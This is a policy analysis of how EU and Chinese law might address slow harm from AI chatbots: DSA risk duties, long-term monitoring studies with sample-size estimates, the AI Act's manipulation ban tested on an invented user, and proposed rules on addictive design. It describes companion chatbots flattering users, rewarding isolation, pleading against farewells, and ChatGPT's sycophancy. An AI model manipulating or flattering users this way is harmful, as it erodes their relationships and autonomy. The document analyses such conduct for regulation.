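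The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed, in a statement carried by the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. But one argument for monitoring in the chapter applies well beyond those companies. According to its section on serious incidents, information about what led to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company hears of it, so companies should keep records beforehand. The argument is even stronger for slow harm, because nobody can go back and survey users as they were before they downloaded the app.

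### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Its search function has about 159 million monthly EU users, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service under these rules, so companion services such as Character.AI remain outside them. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

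Article 34 will require OpenAI to assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, including serious harm to people's mental and physical well-being. Of all the EU duties, this one comes closest to covering slow harm to people's values. OpenAI must also reduce the risks it identifies and pay for an independent audit. But the article does not require any particular method, so a company could assess dependence by reading published studies and interviewing experts, without measuring anything in its own users.

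It is also uncertain whether the duty covers ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people do not experience ChatGPT as a web search tool, and that the designation does not appear to separate its functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which Article 34 would cover. On a narrower reading, OpenAI would have to examine how ChatGPT chooses and ranks sources, but not how a year of nightly conversations affects a lonely user.

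Article 40 lets any qualifying outside researcher request data that is publicly accessible on a service, which is useful for studying social media but much less so for a chatbot whose conversations are private. Researchers who pass a vetting procedure can also request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to investigate Google's AI summaries of search results. A university team might similarly ask OpenAI for the results of its A/B tests, or for two years of anonymised usage records. However, a company can object that it does not have the data requested, so researchers can't use Article 40 to obtain a baseline survey that the company never ran.

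### Why reports of adverse events miss slow harm

Governments could also ask people to report harm as it happens, as doctors and patients already do for the side effects of medicines. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI proposed such a system for AI in 2025. It would give governments evidence of harms from real use and of where new rules were needed, and it could start small and expand. California has adopted a narrow version for companion chatbots, whose operators will have to report how often they refer users to crisis services.

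In a later HAI paper, *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that existing AI laws address pre-defined categories of harm and therefore miss harm that consumers cannot observe. Their example is an AI agent that steers a customer towards products on which the platform earns a commission. This problem also affects reporting systems, because a customer who never sees the better offer has no reason to complain.

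The history of drug safety shows that reports can reveal rare and obvious harms but may miss an increase in a common illness. Doctors discovered the effects of thalidomide around 1961 because it caused limb defects that were rare and obvious. The harm from Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, was much harder to detect because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common in older people anyway. A doctor whose patient had one would not necessarily suspect the drug. The decisive evidence came from a randomised trial of 2,586 people that Merck was running to test whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps. Patients on the drug had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on a placebo, and the gap emerged only after about 18 months.

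Slow harm to people's values is even harder to detect through reports than a heart attack, which is at least a distinct event. A regulator receives a report only if someone notices a change, regards it as harm, suspects the product and takes the trouble to fill in a form.

Even complete reporting would not reveal the harm. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 people drift away from their friends each year, and that heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 110. Among a million heavy users, 110,000 would drift away, 10,000 of them because of the chatbot. Even if all 110,000 reported it, the reports alone would not show that anything was wrong. Drug regulators try to solve this by checking whether a complaint is more common with one drug than with others, but if all the popular chatbots had the same effect, none would stand out.

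Reports are still useful for crises that families and doctors recognise, such as those journalists found among ChatGPT users in 2025. To detect subtler effects, drug regulators search medical and insurance records, and they can order a manufacturer to run further studies after a drug goes on sale. Nobody keeps comparable records of people's values, so the power to order studies matters more for AI.

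### A workable scheme

Suppose a company wants to give its companion chatbot a long-term memory, so it can bring up things a user told it months ago. Before the launch, the company would tell the regulator which effects it will measure and how it will analyse them. This would stop the company from searching the results afterwards for a favourable one.

It would then recruit volunteers and give them a baseline survey about dependence and time spent with other people. The survey should also test behaviour. Participants could solve problems without AI and judge a quarrel between friends from a written account. They would also rank their values and mark the ones they would not want to lose. Years later, researchers could show them these answers and ask whether they stand by any change. This would help distinguish value erosion from ordinary learning, though imperfectly, because a person whose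 values have eroded may approve of the result.

Next, the company would randomly assign half the volunteers to get the memory feature. The other half, called the holdout group, would not get it, so that researchers could measure its effects by comparing the two groups. AI companies already run such comparisons as A/B tests, but this one would last perhaps three years, with a new survey every six months. The surveys would have to include people who had stopped using the app, since it may have helped or harmed them most.

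Researchers appointed by the regulator would analyse the raw data and publish the results, whatever they were. The code of practice has a similar rule for outside experts who test models. A company cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

Finally, the regulator would decide in advance which results require action, because otherwise a company could report harm every year without changing the feature. For example, the company might have to change the feature if the study found a clear harmful effect of any size, and withdraw it if the effect was clearly larger than 0.05 standard deviations.

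### How many people it would take

The number of people needed depends mostly on the smallest effect that the study has to detect. The standard formula for two groups of equal size is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, so a feature with no effect would appear to have an effect in one study out of 20. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. For a difference of 0.05, n is 15.68 divided by 0.0025, or about 6,270. If 40% of the participants drop out, the company has to recruit about 10,450 per group.

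| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group at the end | Recruits per group if 40% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 2,610 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 10,450 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 65,330 |

A difference as small as 0.05 standard deviations matters when a product has a huge audience. Suppose dependence follows a bell curve and becomes serious at two standard deviations above the average. About 2.28% of people are beyond that point. If a feature moved everyone up by 0.05 standard deviations, the share would rise to 2.56%. Among 159 million users, that is roughly 450,000 more people with a serious problem.

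Losing only 40% of participants over three years would be a good result. The survey of Character.AI users lost 63% in one year, and a three-year study with that yearly loss would need about 16,900 recruits in each group. Extra recruits restore the study's precision, but they do not remove the bias that arises if the memory feature affects who stays.

If people's answers to the baseline survey correlate at 0.6 with their later ones, adjusting for them cuts the number of people needed at the end from 6,270 to about 4,010. If the study measures ten unrelated outcomes, a harmless feature would have a 40% chance of causing at least one false alarm. To prevent this, the study could use a stricter test for each outcome, which would take about 10,650 people per group, or name one or two main outcomes in advance.

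A regulator could also use a study of this size to clear a company. With 6,270 people left in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.035 standard deviations, so if the measured difference were zero, the regulator could rule out a harmful effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

### The shortage of people who don't use AI

A holdout group shows what a feature does, but everyone in it still uses the chatbot. To find out what chatbots do to people overall, researchers would need a comparison group who don't use them. More than a billion people now use AI, and in many countries those who don't are an unusual group. They may be older or poorer, or object to AI on principle, and any of these could explain a difference between their values and those of users.

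In an earlier Merck trial, patients taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients taking another painkiller, naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, and Merck attributed the gap to naproxen, which it thought protected the heart. A study that only compared a warm chatbot with a cold one would leave a similar doubt about whether the warm one had harmed people or the cold one had helped them.

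Researchers could pay randomly chosen users to give up chatbots for a time, as economists did with Facebook in 2018. Few people would agree to give them up for three years, and those who did would still meet AI at work and in search results. Holdout groups have the same problem, because a user who lacks a feature in one app can find it in another. If a third of the holdout group did this, the measured difference would shrink by a third, and the study would need 2.25 times as many people, or about 14,100 per group.

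Adding more participants to a study that compares users with non-users would not help it detect changes that spread from person to person. If chatbots made a whole society less tolerant of disagreement, people who had never used one would change too, because their friends and colleagues had, and the study would find no difference between the two groups. Long-running social surveys, some of which began decades before chatbots, could reveal the change, but they could not show that AI had caused it, because so much else changes in a society over ten years.

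### Objections

The most serious objection is about privacy, because the scheme would create detailed records of people's values, friendships and weaknesses, which a company could use to manipulate them more effectively. The scheme can limit this danger by using about 21,000 volunteers rather than surveillance of every user, and the independent researchers could withhold the survey answers from the company. The people most dependent on a chatbot may refuse to take part, in which case the study would probably understate the harm, but that seems better than monitoring everyone's private conversations.

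Cost is a weaker objection, at least for large companies. Paying 20,900 volunteers $15 for each of seven surveys would cost about $2.2 million over three years. Even with staff and analysis added, the total would be trivial for OpenAI. The same expense could ruin a small maker of companion apps, whose product might be riskier than ChatGPT. Exempting small companies, as the DSA's threshold does, would leave out some of the products that most need study. A shared study of several apps, funded by a levy on them all, would be fairer, although an app with a few thousand users could never yield a precise result of its own.

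Critics can also object that companies would be assessing their own products. Merck's reading of its naproxen trial suggests how this can go wrong even when the data are accurate, since the company chose the explanation that suited it. Registering the analysis in advance and giving the data to researchers the regulator has chosen would solve much of this problem. But the company would still control the product and could secretly give participants a better-behaved chatbot, so the researchers would need the power to check that participants were using the same version as everyone else.

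The hardest problem is that a company may prefer not to know whether its product harms users. In the earlier example of a harmful but profitable feature, the company gained $44.02 per user because it would probably never have to pay for the harm. If monitoring made payment likely enough, the company would have to drop the feature. It could therefore gain up to $44.02 per user by not monitoring, and a voluntary scheme would attract mainly the companies with the least to hide. The penalty for failing to monitor would have to exceed that gain.

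Legislators could make companies less afraid to monitor users by limiting how courts may use the results. The EU already does this to a small extent. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that a serious incident report from the maker of a powerful model is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies would probably ask for more, such as a rule that plaintiffs cannot use monitoring data at all. Such a rule would make companies more willing to monitor, but it would also deprive injured users of what is likely to be their best evidence.

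## The EU ban on manipulative AI systems

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act also bans some AI practices outright, and its first two points concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that manipulate or deceive people, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both have applied since 2 February 2025, including to the ordinary assistants and companion chatbots that fall outside the Act's monitoring duties.

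Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour.
3. They do this by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
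4. The result is significant harm to them or to someone else, or such harm is reasonably likely.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain these terms most fully. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

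Jonas, an invented example, is 38, has a steady job and lives alone in Leipzig. For 18 months he has talked to a companion chatbot for about an hour every evening. It tells him that he is unusually perceptive, agrees whenever he complains about his friends, and is warmest on the evenings when he stays in. In that time he has gone from seeing friends twice a week to once a month, though he never decided to drop anyone. He has lost no money, he isn't ill, and he describes himself as content. The company trained the chatbot on users' ratings. It never meant to isolate anyone, but it also didn't test whether the chatbot would.

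### Manipulation without intent

Subliminal techniques influence people without their noticing, for example by flashing an image too quickly to see. The European Commission notes that such techniques may affect how people form values and opinions and make decisions. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to, or objectively aim to, steer people's behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. They typically exploit a bias or a psychological weakness.

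The flattery directed at Jonas fits this last description best. The compliments can be unlawful even though he sees them, because the European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, extends the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist.

The ban covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but under the European Commission's reading it can apply whatever the maker intended, including when a chatbot learns manipulation from its training data or because manipulation earns it better ratings. Article 5 covers effects as well as objectives, so the maker does not have to intend the change in behaviour or the harm either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the coverage of effects to amendments by the European Parliament, which also added manipulative and deceptive techniques to a proposal that had covered only subliminal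 ones.

If the ban required proof of intent, it would miss most of what chatbots do wrong, because these faults are often unintended results of training. OpenAI, for example, did not intend ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025.

The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation from the ban if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The company behind Jonas's chatbot took none, so it would struggle to use this exemption. It could still argue that the chatbot is simply friendly. The best evidence against this argument would be logs showing that the chatbot became warmer when he cancelled plans.

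### A decision spread over 18 months

The change in Jonas's behaviour is large enough to count as material. An authority would normally assess how the system affects an average member of the group that uses it. But where the manipulation is personalised, the European Commission lets authorities assess the effect on a particular person instead. That approach fits this case because the chatbot has learned what Jonas likes to hear.

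It is harder to say whether the chatbot impaired Jonas's ability to make an informed decision. He knew every evening that he could go out, but the Commission's definition of an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Nobody told him that an hour of the chatbot's agreement each night might make his friends seem tiresome, so an authority could reasonably argue that he was uninformed under that definition.

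Then it would have to identify the decision. If his evenings out declined steadily, he missed about 70 of them over the 18 months, and missing any one of them did him no noticeable damage. Article 5(1)(a) refers to "a decision", so the company's lawyers would ask which one caused significant harm. The guidelines are looser and describe people who "behave in a way or … take a decision" that they otherwise would not have, so a gradual withdrawal is enough under their wording.

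The looser reading seems better, because Recital 29 mentions harms "that may be accumulated over time", which would make little sense if each decision had to be harmful by itself. But this phrase comes right after a passage about vulnerable people, so a company could argue that it applies only to Article 5(1)(b). The Commission has also advised authorities to interpret all the bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines in the Act.

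### What counts as significant harm

The Act does not define significant harm. The European Commission takes it to mean a significant adverse impact on physical or psychological health, or on financial and economic interests. Authorities should consider how severe the harm is, whether its effects accumulate, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed.

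Slow harm can qualify under these criteria. The guidelines acknowledge that psychological harms "may accumulate over time and may not be immediately apparent", although they are harder to measure. On addiction-like behaviour, the Commission adds that it does not matter when the harm occurs, as long as it is reasonably likely to occur. This is an advantage over the Act's rules on serious incidents, which apply only after something happens on a particular day.

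As an example of psychological harm, the European Commission describes a companion app that uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. But its list of systems unlikely to cause significant harm also includes a companion chatbot, one with a humanlike, emotionally responsive design that makes users more engaged, as long as it avoids other manipulative or deceptive practices that are likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency".

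The second example is nearly circular, since it amounts to calling a companion harmless when it does no serious harm. It still matters in practice, because it means authorities should not treat engagement itself as a harm, and any company under investigation will claim that its product fits the example.

Jonas's case probably fails at this point. He has lost most of his friends, which may well make him unhappy in five years, but today he is healthy and content. If he has also stopped caring about friends who argue with him, that is value erosion, which is not on the Commission's list of harms. The list is open, because the recital introduces health and money with the words "in particular". The guidelines also mention social isolation as a possible significant harm to adults, though in an example about a chatbot that incites disadvantaged people to violence. An authority could build on this,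 but it would be the first to treat the loss of friends as significant harm in itself.

### The causal link

The ban requires less proof of causation than most lawsuits do. The causal link has to be plausible or reasonably likely, whereas the traditional rule for damages requires it to be more than 50% probable. An authority can also act before anyone has been injured if harm is reasonably likely among users in general, so it could use average results from trials that would not win Jonas a lawsuit. Parliament's draft of June 2023, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), referred to harm that was "likely". The final text uses "reasonably likely", which the European Commission considers to depend largely on whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

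Providers are not responsible for outside causes they could not have foreseen. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life. Jonas's company would point out that two of his friends had babies during those 18 months and a third moved to Hamburg. It would also cite the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, which found no measurable effect of warmth on social health after a month. The authority could reply that the same trial found more attachment, and that a month is too short to rule out an effect over 18 months.

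### Vulnerable users

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A violation is easier to prove because an authority does not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to decide. The European Commission explains that these people's vulnerabilities already limit that ability.

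Jonas is not in any of the protected groups. His obvious weakness is loneliness, which the Commission's guidelines expressly exclude from Article 5(1)(b) because anyone can be lonely, though the Commission allows that exploiting loneliness may break Article 5(1)(a). Temporary unemployment, heavy debt and migration status can all count as specific situations under Article 5(1)(b). Excluding loneliness is odd in the case of companion chatbots, because a company that markets one to lonely people is relying on that vulnerability.

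Children get much more protection. One example in the guidelines is a humanlike system that fosters unhealthy emotional attachment in children and distorts their understanding of real relationships. The Commission also recognises that products designed to keep children dependent may help shape their values and beliefs, and recommends precaution where the harm is uncertain.

### Changing one fact at a time

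Each row below changes one fact in Jonas's case and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed fact | Effect on the case | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas becomes severely depressed as he withdraws | This is significant harm, though the company may blame other causes | Probably |
| The chatbot flatters him into spending €30,000 of savings on a worthless investment | There is now a single decision and a large financial loss | Probably |
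| Jonas is 15 | Article 5(1)(b) applies, and less serious harm can count as significant | Probably |
| A long trial shows that the chatbot doubles the rate of severe depression among its users | Significant harm is reasonably likely, even though Jonas himself is well | Probably |
| Jonas is deep in debt, and the chatbot plays on his money worries to keep him talking | Article 5(1)(b) may apply, but he has still suffered no clear harm | Doubtful |
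| A memo shows that the company trained the chatbot to discourage evenings out, because isolated users renew more often | The objective is now plain, but the harm is the same | Doubtful |
| The company tested for flattery before launch and reduced it | The remaining flattery may count as incidental | Probably not |
| The chatbot is warm, but does not flatter him or encourage him to stay in | It closely resembles the Commission's example of a harmless companion | No |

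The memo would help show that the company could foresee harm, but an authority would still have to show that the harm was significant. A company could therefore deliberately separate people from their friends to sell subscriptions and still escape the ban, if those people stayed healthy and solvent.

Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) makes the related criticism that the guidelines could be read as permitting manipulation that is not meant to cause harm, such as when it benefits the user or improves a service. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and considers this chatbot unlikely to do significant harm.

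The company with the memo might still break other laws. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that lead consumers into purchases or other transactions, and it doesn't require significant harm. The proposed Digital Fairness Act may add rules on addictive design.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €700 million. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) explains that for smaller businesses the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000. Authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall its system, generally within 15 working days.

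Such an order may deter companies more than the fine does. Suppose a feature adds 2% to a company's revenue every year for eight years, at no extra cost. At a discount rate of 10%, the feature is worth 10.7% of a year's revenue today, so it would be profitable even if the company were certain to receive the maximum fine of 7% tomorrow. On these assumptions, the fine alone deters only features that add less than about 1.3% to revenue. An order to remove the feature also takes away its future earnings. For the feature that earned $10 per user per year, removing it after two years would cut its present value per user from $53.35 to $17.36.

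National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of other products, enforce the ban in most cases. As with the monitoring duties, the Commission's AI Office would investigate ChatGPT, and a German authority would investigate Jonas's companion app if it runs on another company's model. Under the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Commission also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine.

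Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to an authority, so Jonas's sister could complain for him. The European Commission says people affected by a banned practice can also ask a national court directly for an interim injunction, which would stop the practice while the case continued.

The Omnibus also makes some evidence harder to use. According to its preamble, officials may use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. If OpenAI's yearly risk assessment showed widespread dependence, the AI Office would need OpenAI's consent to use the assessment in an Article 5 case, or would have to obtain the evidence again with its own powers.

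By early December 2026, no authority appears to have publicly brought a case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b). Authorities have had little time to do so. The 2025 guidelines expected enforcement to start in August 2025, but the European Commission's May review of the bans gave the date as 2 August 2026. Many countries were also slow to prepare. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act had only eight entries out of 27.

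The Omnibus left the two bans on manipulation in place. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not suspend or delay any existing prohibition. It added two new bans, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

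### Is the harm threshold too high?

The main argument against the threshold is that it limits the ban to harm that people would notice anyway. A suicide or the loss of someone's savings will usually bring a lawsuit, a newspaper story or a police inquiry. Jonas's case brings none of these, so he needs a regulator most, but the ban probably doesn't cover him. To show that harm was reasonably likely, an authority would want measurements of users over years, and companies have no clear duty to collect them.

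Harm spread thinly over millions of people raises a further difficulty. The European Commission lets authorities consider the number of victims, but it always requires the effects on individuals to be significant. Hardly anyone would notice a feature that made every user slightly more dependent. But in the earlier calculation for ChatGPT's European users, a small shift of this kind gave about 450,000 more people a serious problem, and the harm to them could be significant. The threshold therefore does not rule out a case based on small average effects, if the authority has a study large enough to detect them.

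There is also good reason for a threshold, because a ban on all hidden influence, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, would catch many harmless or useful products. Advertisers, teachers and doctors all try to change what people do, and apps that help people stop smoking are designed to do the same. Consumer law can deal with milder manipulation, with lower penalties.

Defenders of the ban can also reply that it influences companies before they release a product. Companies have to consider a chatbot's likely effects before release, and the European Commission expects them to build in safeguards, such as safe design and user controls. A legal department that is unsure what the ban covers may tell engineers to avoid anything close to it. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a company that drops a manipulative feature before launch has no reason to announce it. But deterrence depends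 on the chance of being fined, and companies have yet to see anyone fined. The rule's vagueness can also weaken deterrence, because a company can convince itself that its companion chatbot is the kind the guidelines describe as harmless.

The European Commission can easily change the guidelines because it does not need a vote in Parliament. It has promised to review them when experience, technology or court rulings make it necessary. It could add a case like Jonas's to its examples of significant harm, or state that losing most of one's friends counts as harm even if one feels content. Either change would help authorities that want to act. However, the Commission could not remove the words "significant harm" from the Act, and the Court of Justice could reject the new reading.

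The Commission is in no hurry to revise the bans. Most of the member states it consulted for its May review saw no need for changes, partly because nobody had any experience of enforcement. Of the 547 organisations and individuals who answered a public consultation, slightly more than 10% proposed new prohibitions. Several raised addictive design, and the Commission replied that the existing bans already cover the worst cases and promised to monitor the rest. Revision could stall, because authorities may hesitate to bring an untested case about slow harm, and without cases the Commission will have little experience on which to base changes.

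The new bans on sexual images show that legislators can write a prohibition differently, without requiring proof that a particular victim suffered significant harm. The Commission had concluded that Article 5(1)(a) and (b) did not cover such images, because the systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. Under the new rules, according to their preamble, a provider breaks the law if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates the images and it has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

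A similar ban could cover companion chatbots that reproducibly discourage users from seeing other people. An authority could test for this in a few days with simulated users, instead of following real ones for years. Such behaviour would be harder to define than sexual images, which officials can usually recognise on sight. A chatbot that tells a user to stay away from a friend may be isolating the user, or the user may have said that the friend hits them.

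## Rules on features that encourage dependence

A law that bans a particular design, or requires every product to have a particular safeguard, avoids most of the difficulties in Jonas's case. Legislators judge the risk in advance, so an inspector can simply open an account and check whether the product complies. Similarly, a police officer enforcing a speed limit has to show how fast a driver was going but not that the driver hurt anyone. Such laws suit slow harm because a company can break them on the day it releases a product, years before any user has a provable injury.

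The drawback of regulating specific features is that legislators have to choose the right ones, usually with less information than the company has. Many of these laws also only partly take this approach, because they define some features by their likely effects. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot displays a reminder after two hours, but to enforce a ban on designs "likely to create emotional dependencies", someone still has to establish what a design is likely to do.

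### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 and announced it the same day in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). It is not law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the Act entered into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state.

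Article 10 would prohibit companies from designing or running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Digital Services Act has similar wording, but it covers only online platforms. Article 10 would cover any business with an online interface, including the maker of a small companion app. An annex lists ten practices that would always be unlawful, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation.

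Most of the ten banned practices concern shopping, such as false claims that a product is nearly sold out. Two could matter for companion chatbots: fake notifications that someone has contacted the user, and repeated pressure to reverse a decision. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that popular companion apps responded to roughly four in ten farewells with guilt, pleading or a similar tactic. A chatbot that pleads with a user to stay is arguably pressing them to reverse a decision. But the company could reply that the ban covers only interface features such as buttons and menus, not conversation.

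Article 17 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let adults switch off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would do so, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions among these features. Citing a leaked draft, the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney reports in *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) that the rule covers AI interactions that simulate a personal relationship to keep people talking, so a user could ask for a chatbot that answers questions without acting as a friend.

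Article 3(3) of the proposal may be more useful to Jonas. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that it would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the term in consumer law for choices such as whether to buy something. An authority applying the AI Act's ban on manipulation would struggle to say which of Jonas's decisions caused significant harm. Under the proposal, it could treat spending another hour with the chatbot as the decision and argue that the company had unfairly influenced that decision, without having to prove that the hour damaged his health or finances.

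The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. Article 5(3) would include people in personal circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Loneliness cannot qualify under the AI Act's rule on vulnerable groups. It could under the proposal, but only if it was severe, so Jonas would probably not be covered.

Other provisions cover AI agents that act on people's behalf, and Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* mentions shopping agents in particular. These provisions are more relevant to manipulation of purchases than to emotional dependence.

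The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. National authorities could also impose fines, and the maximum would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. Breaking one of the Act's specific digital rules, such as by failing to provide the off switch, would automatically count as unfair, so the authority would not need to show that the practice had changed anyone's behaviour.

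### Why the default matters

The Commission considered but rejected switching addictive features off by default, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from. She notes that 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. In its position paper *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), EDRi had asked that features encouraging people to spend time or money be off by default.

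The choice of default makes a large difference to the company. The previous section described a feature that adds 2% to revenue for eight years and is worth 10.7% of a year's revenue today. If one user in ten switched it off, and those users were typical, the company would lose about 1.1% of a year's revenue. The off switch is easy to enforce mainly because it costs the company so little. A fine of 6% would be enough to make the company provide it, even if the chance of being fined were only about 18%. If the feature were off by default and one user in ten switched it on, the company would lose 9.6%, which is more than the maximum fine.

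ITIF (2026), a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, thinks even an off switch goes too far. It argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a test based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television. ITIF is right that researchers have not shown clinical addiction to chatbots. But anyone who wants the feature can still use it, so requiring an off switch needs less evidence than a ban. Eastmoney reports that the Commission expects the whole Act to cost businesses €678 million a year and bring benefits of €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time saved. These figures cover shopping traps and subscriptions as well as addictive design, so they do not show that the off switch alone would be worthwhile.

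### Children and the KIDS Act

The Commission proposed stricter rules for children on 17 September 2026, in the EU KIDS Act, which is also not yet law. Article 14 would cover companion chatbots and general assistants that minors can access. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that makers of these systems would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. They would also have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards. Monitoring after release would come closer to the long-term monitoring that EU law now lacks, although micro and small enterprises would be exempt from it.

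Another part of Article 14 is much easier to check. By default, a chatbot would not be allowed to use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. An inspector could open an account as a 14-year-old, mention a dog's name, and ask the chatbot for the name the next day.

Roeingh points out that memory can also protect a child. A chatbot that keeps no record of a conversation about suicide may miss a warning sign the next evening, so the proposal makes an exception for safety. But a chatbot cannot predict which details will matter later. A company might keep everything as a precaution, and an inspector would then have to check both whether the chatbot had a memory and how it used it.

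The ban on fostering dependence raises the harder question of where attachment ends and dependence begins. Roeingh observes that a child can feel they have a relationship with a chatbot that never calls itself a friend, simply because it is always agreeable, and that training often makes it so. Article 14 does not expressly regulate training. The company would have to predict which of its training choices might make a ten-year-old dependent, and an inspector would have to judge that prediction.

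### What the EU has already done about addictive design

The Commission can already act against very large platforms under the Digital Services Act. In its reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) said it had preliminarily found in February that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, and that it had open proceedings against Instagram and Facebook. The TikTok features at issue included infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss.

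The European Commission opened its TikTok case in February 2024 and took two years to reach even a preliminary finding on some of the internet's best-known features. A ban on named features would have been quicker to apply, because nobody disputes that TikTok has infinite scroll, though TikTok could still have challenged the ban itself. The case-by-case approach did let the Commission examine how TikTok's features worked together, which a list of separate features might miss.

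If the Digital Services Act's risk rules turn out to cover ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, the Commission could also demand changes to its design without waiting for the Digital Fairness Act.

### China's ban on fostering dependence

China already has binding rules that protect adults as well as children. Its Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover AI that imitates human personality and provides sustained emotional interaction. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), providers must not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or "undermine users' real-world interpersonal relationships".

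These words closely describe Jonas's chatbot. The prohibition does not separately require significant harm, so his good health would not protect the company. But officials would still have broad discretion to decide when agreement becomes excessive. The same list of prohibited practices starts with content that endangers national security or promotes separatism, so companies may pay most attention to the authorities' main concerns.

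CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction* reports that providers must remind users that they are talking to a machine, issue a reminder after more than two hours of continuous interaction, and intervene when their systems detect signs of excessive reliance. An inspector can easily test the reminders. But the duty to intervene depends on the provider's own detection system, so a provider with a poor one would rarely have to intervene.

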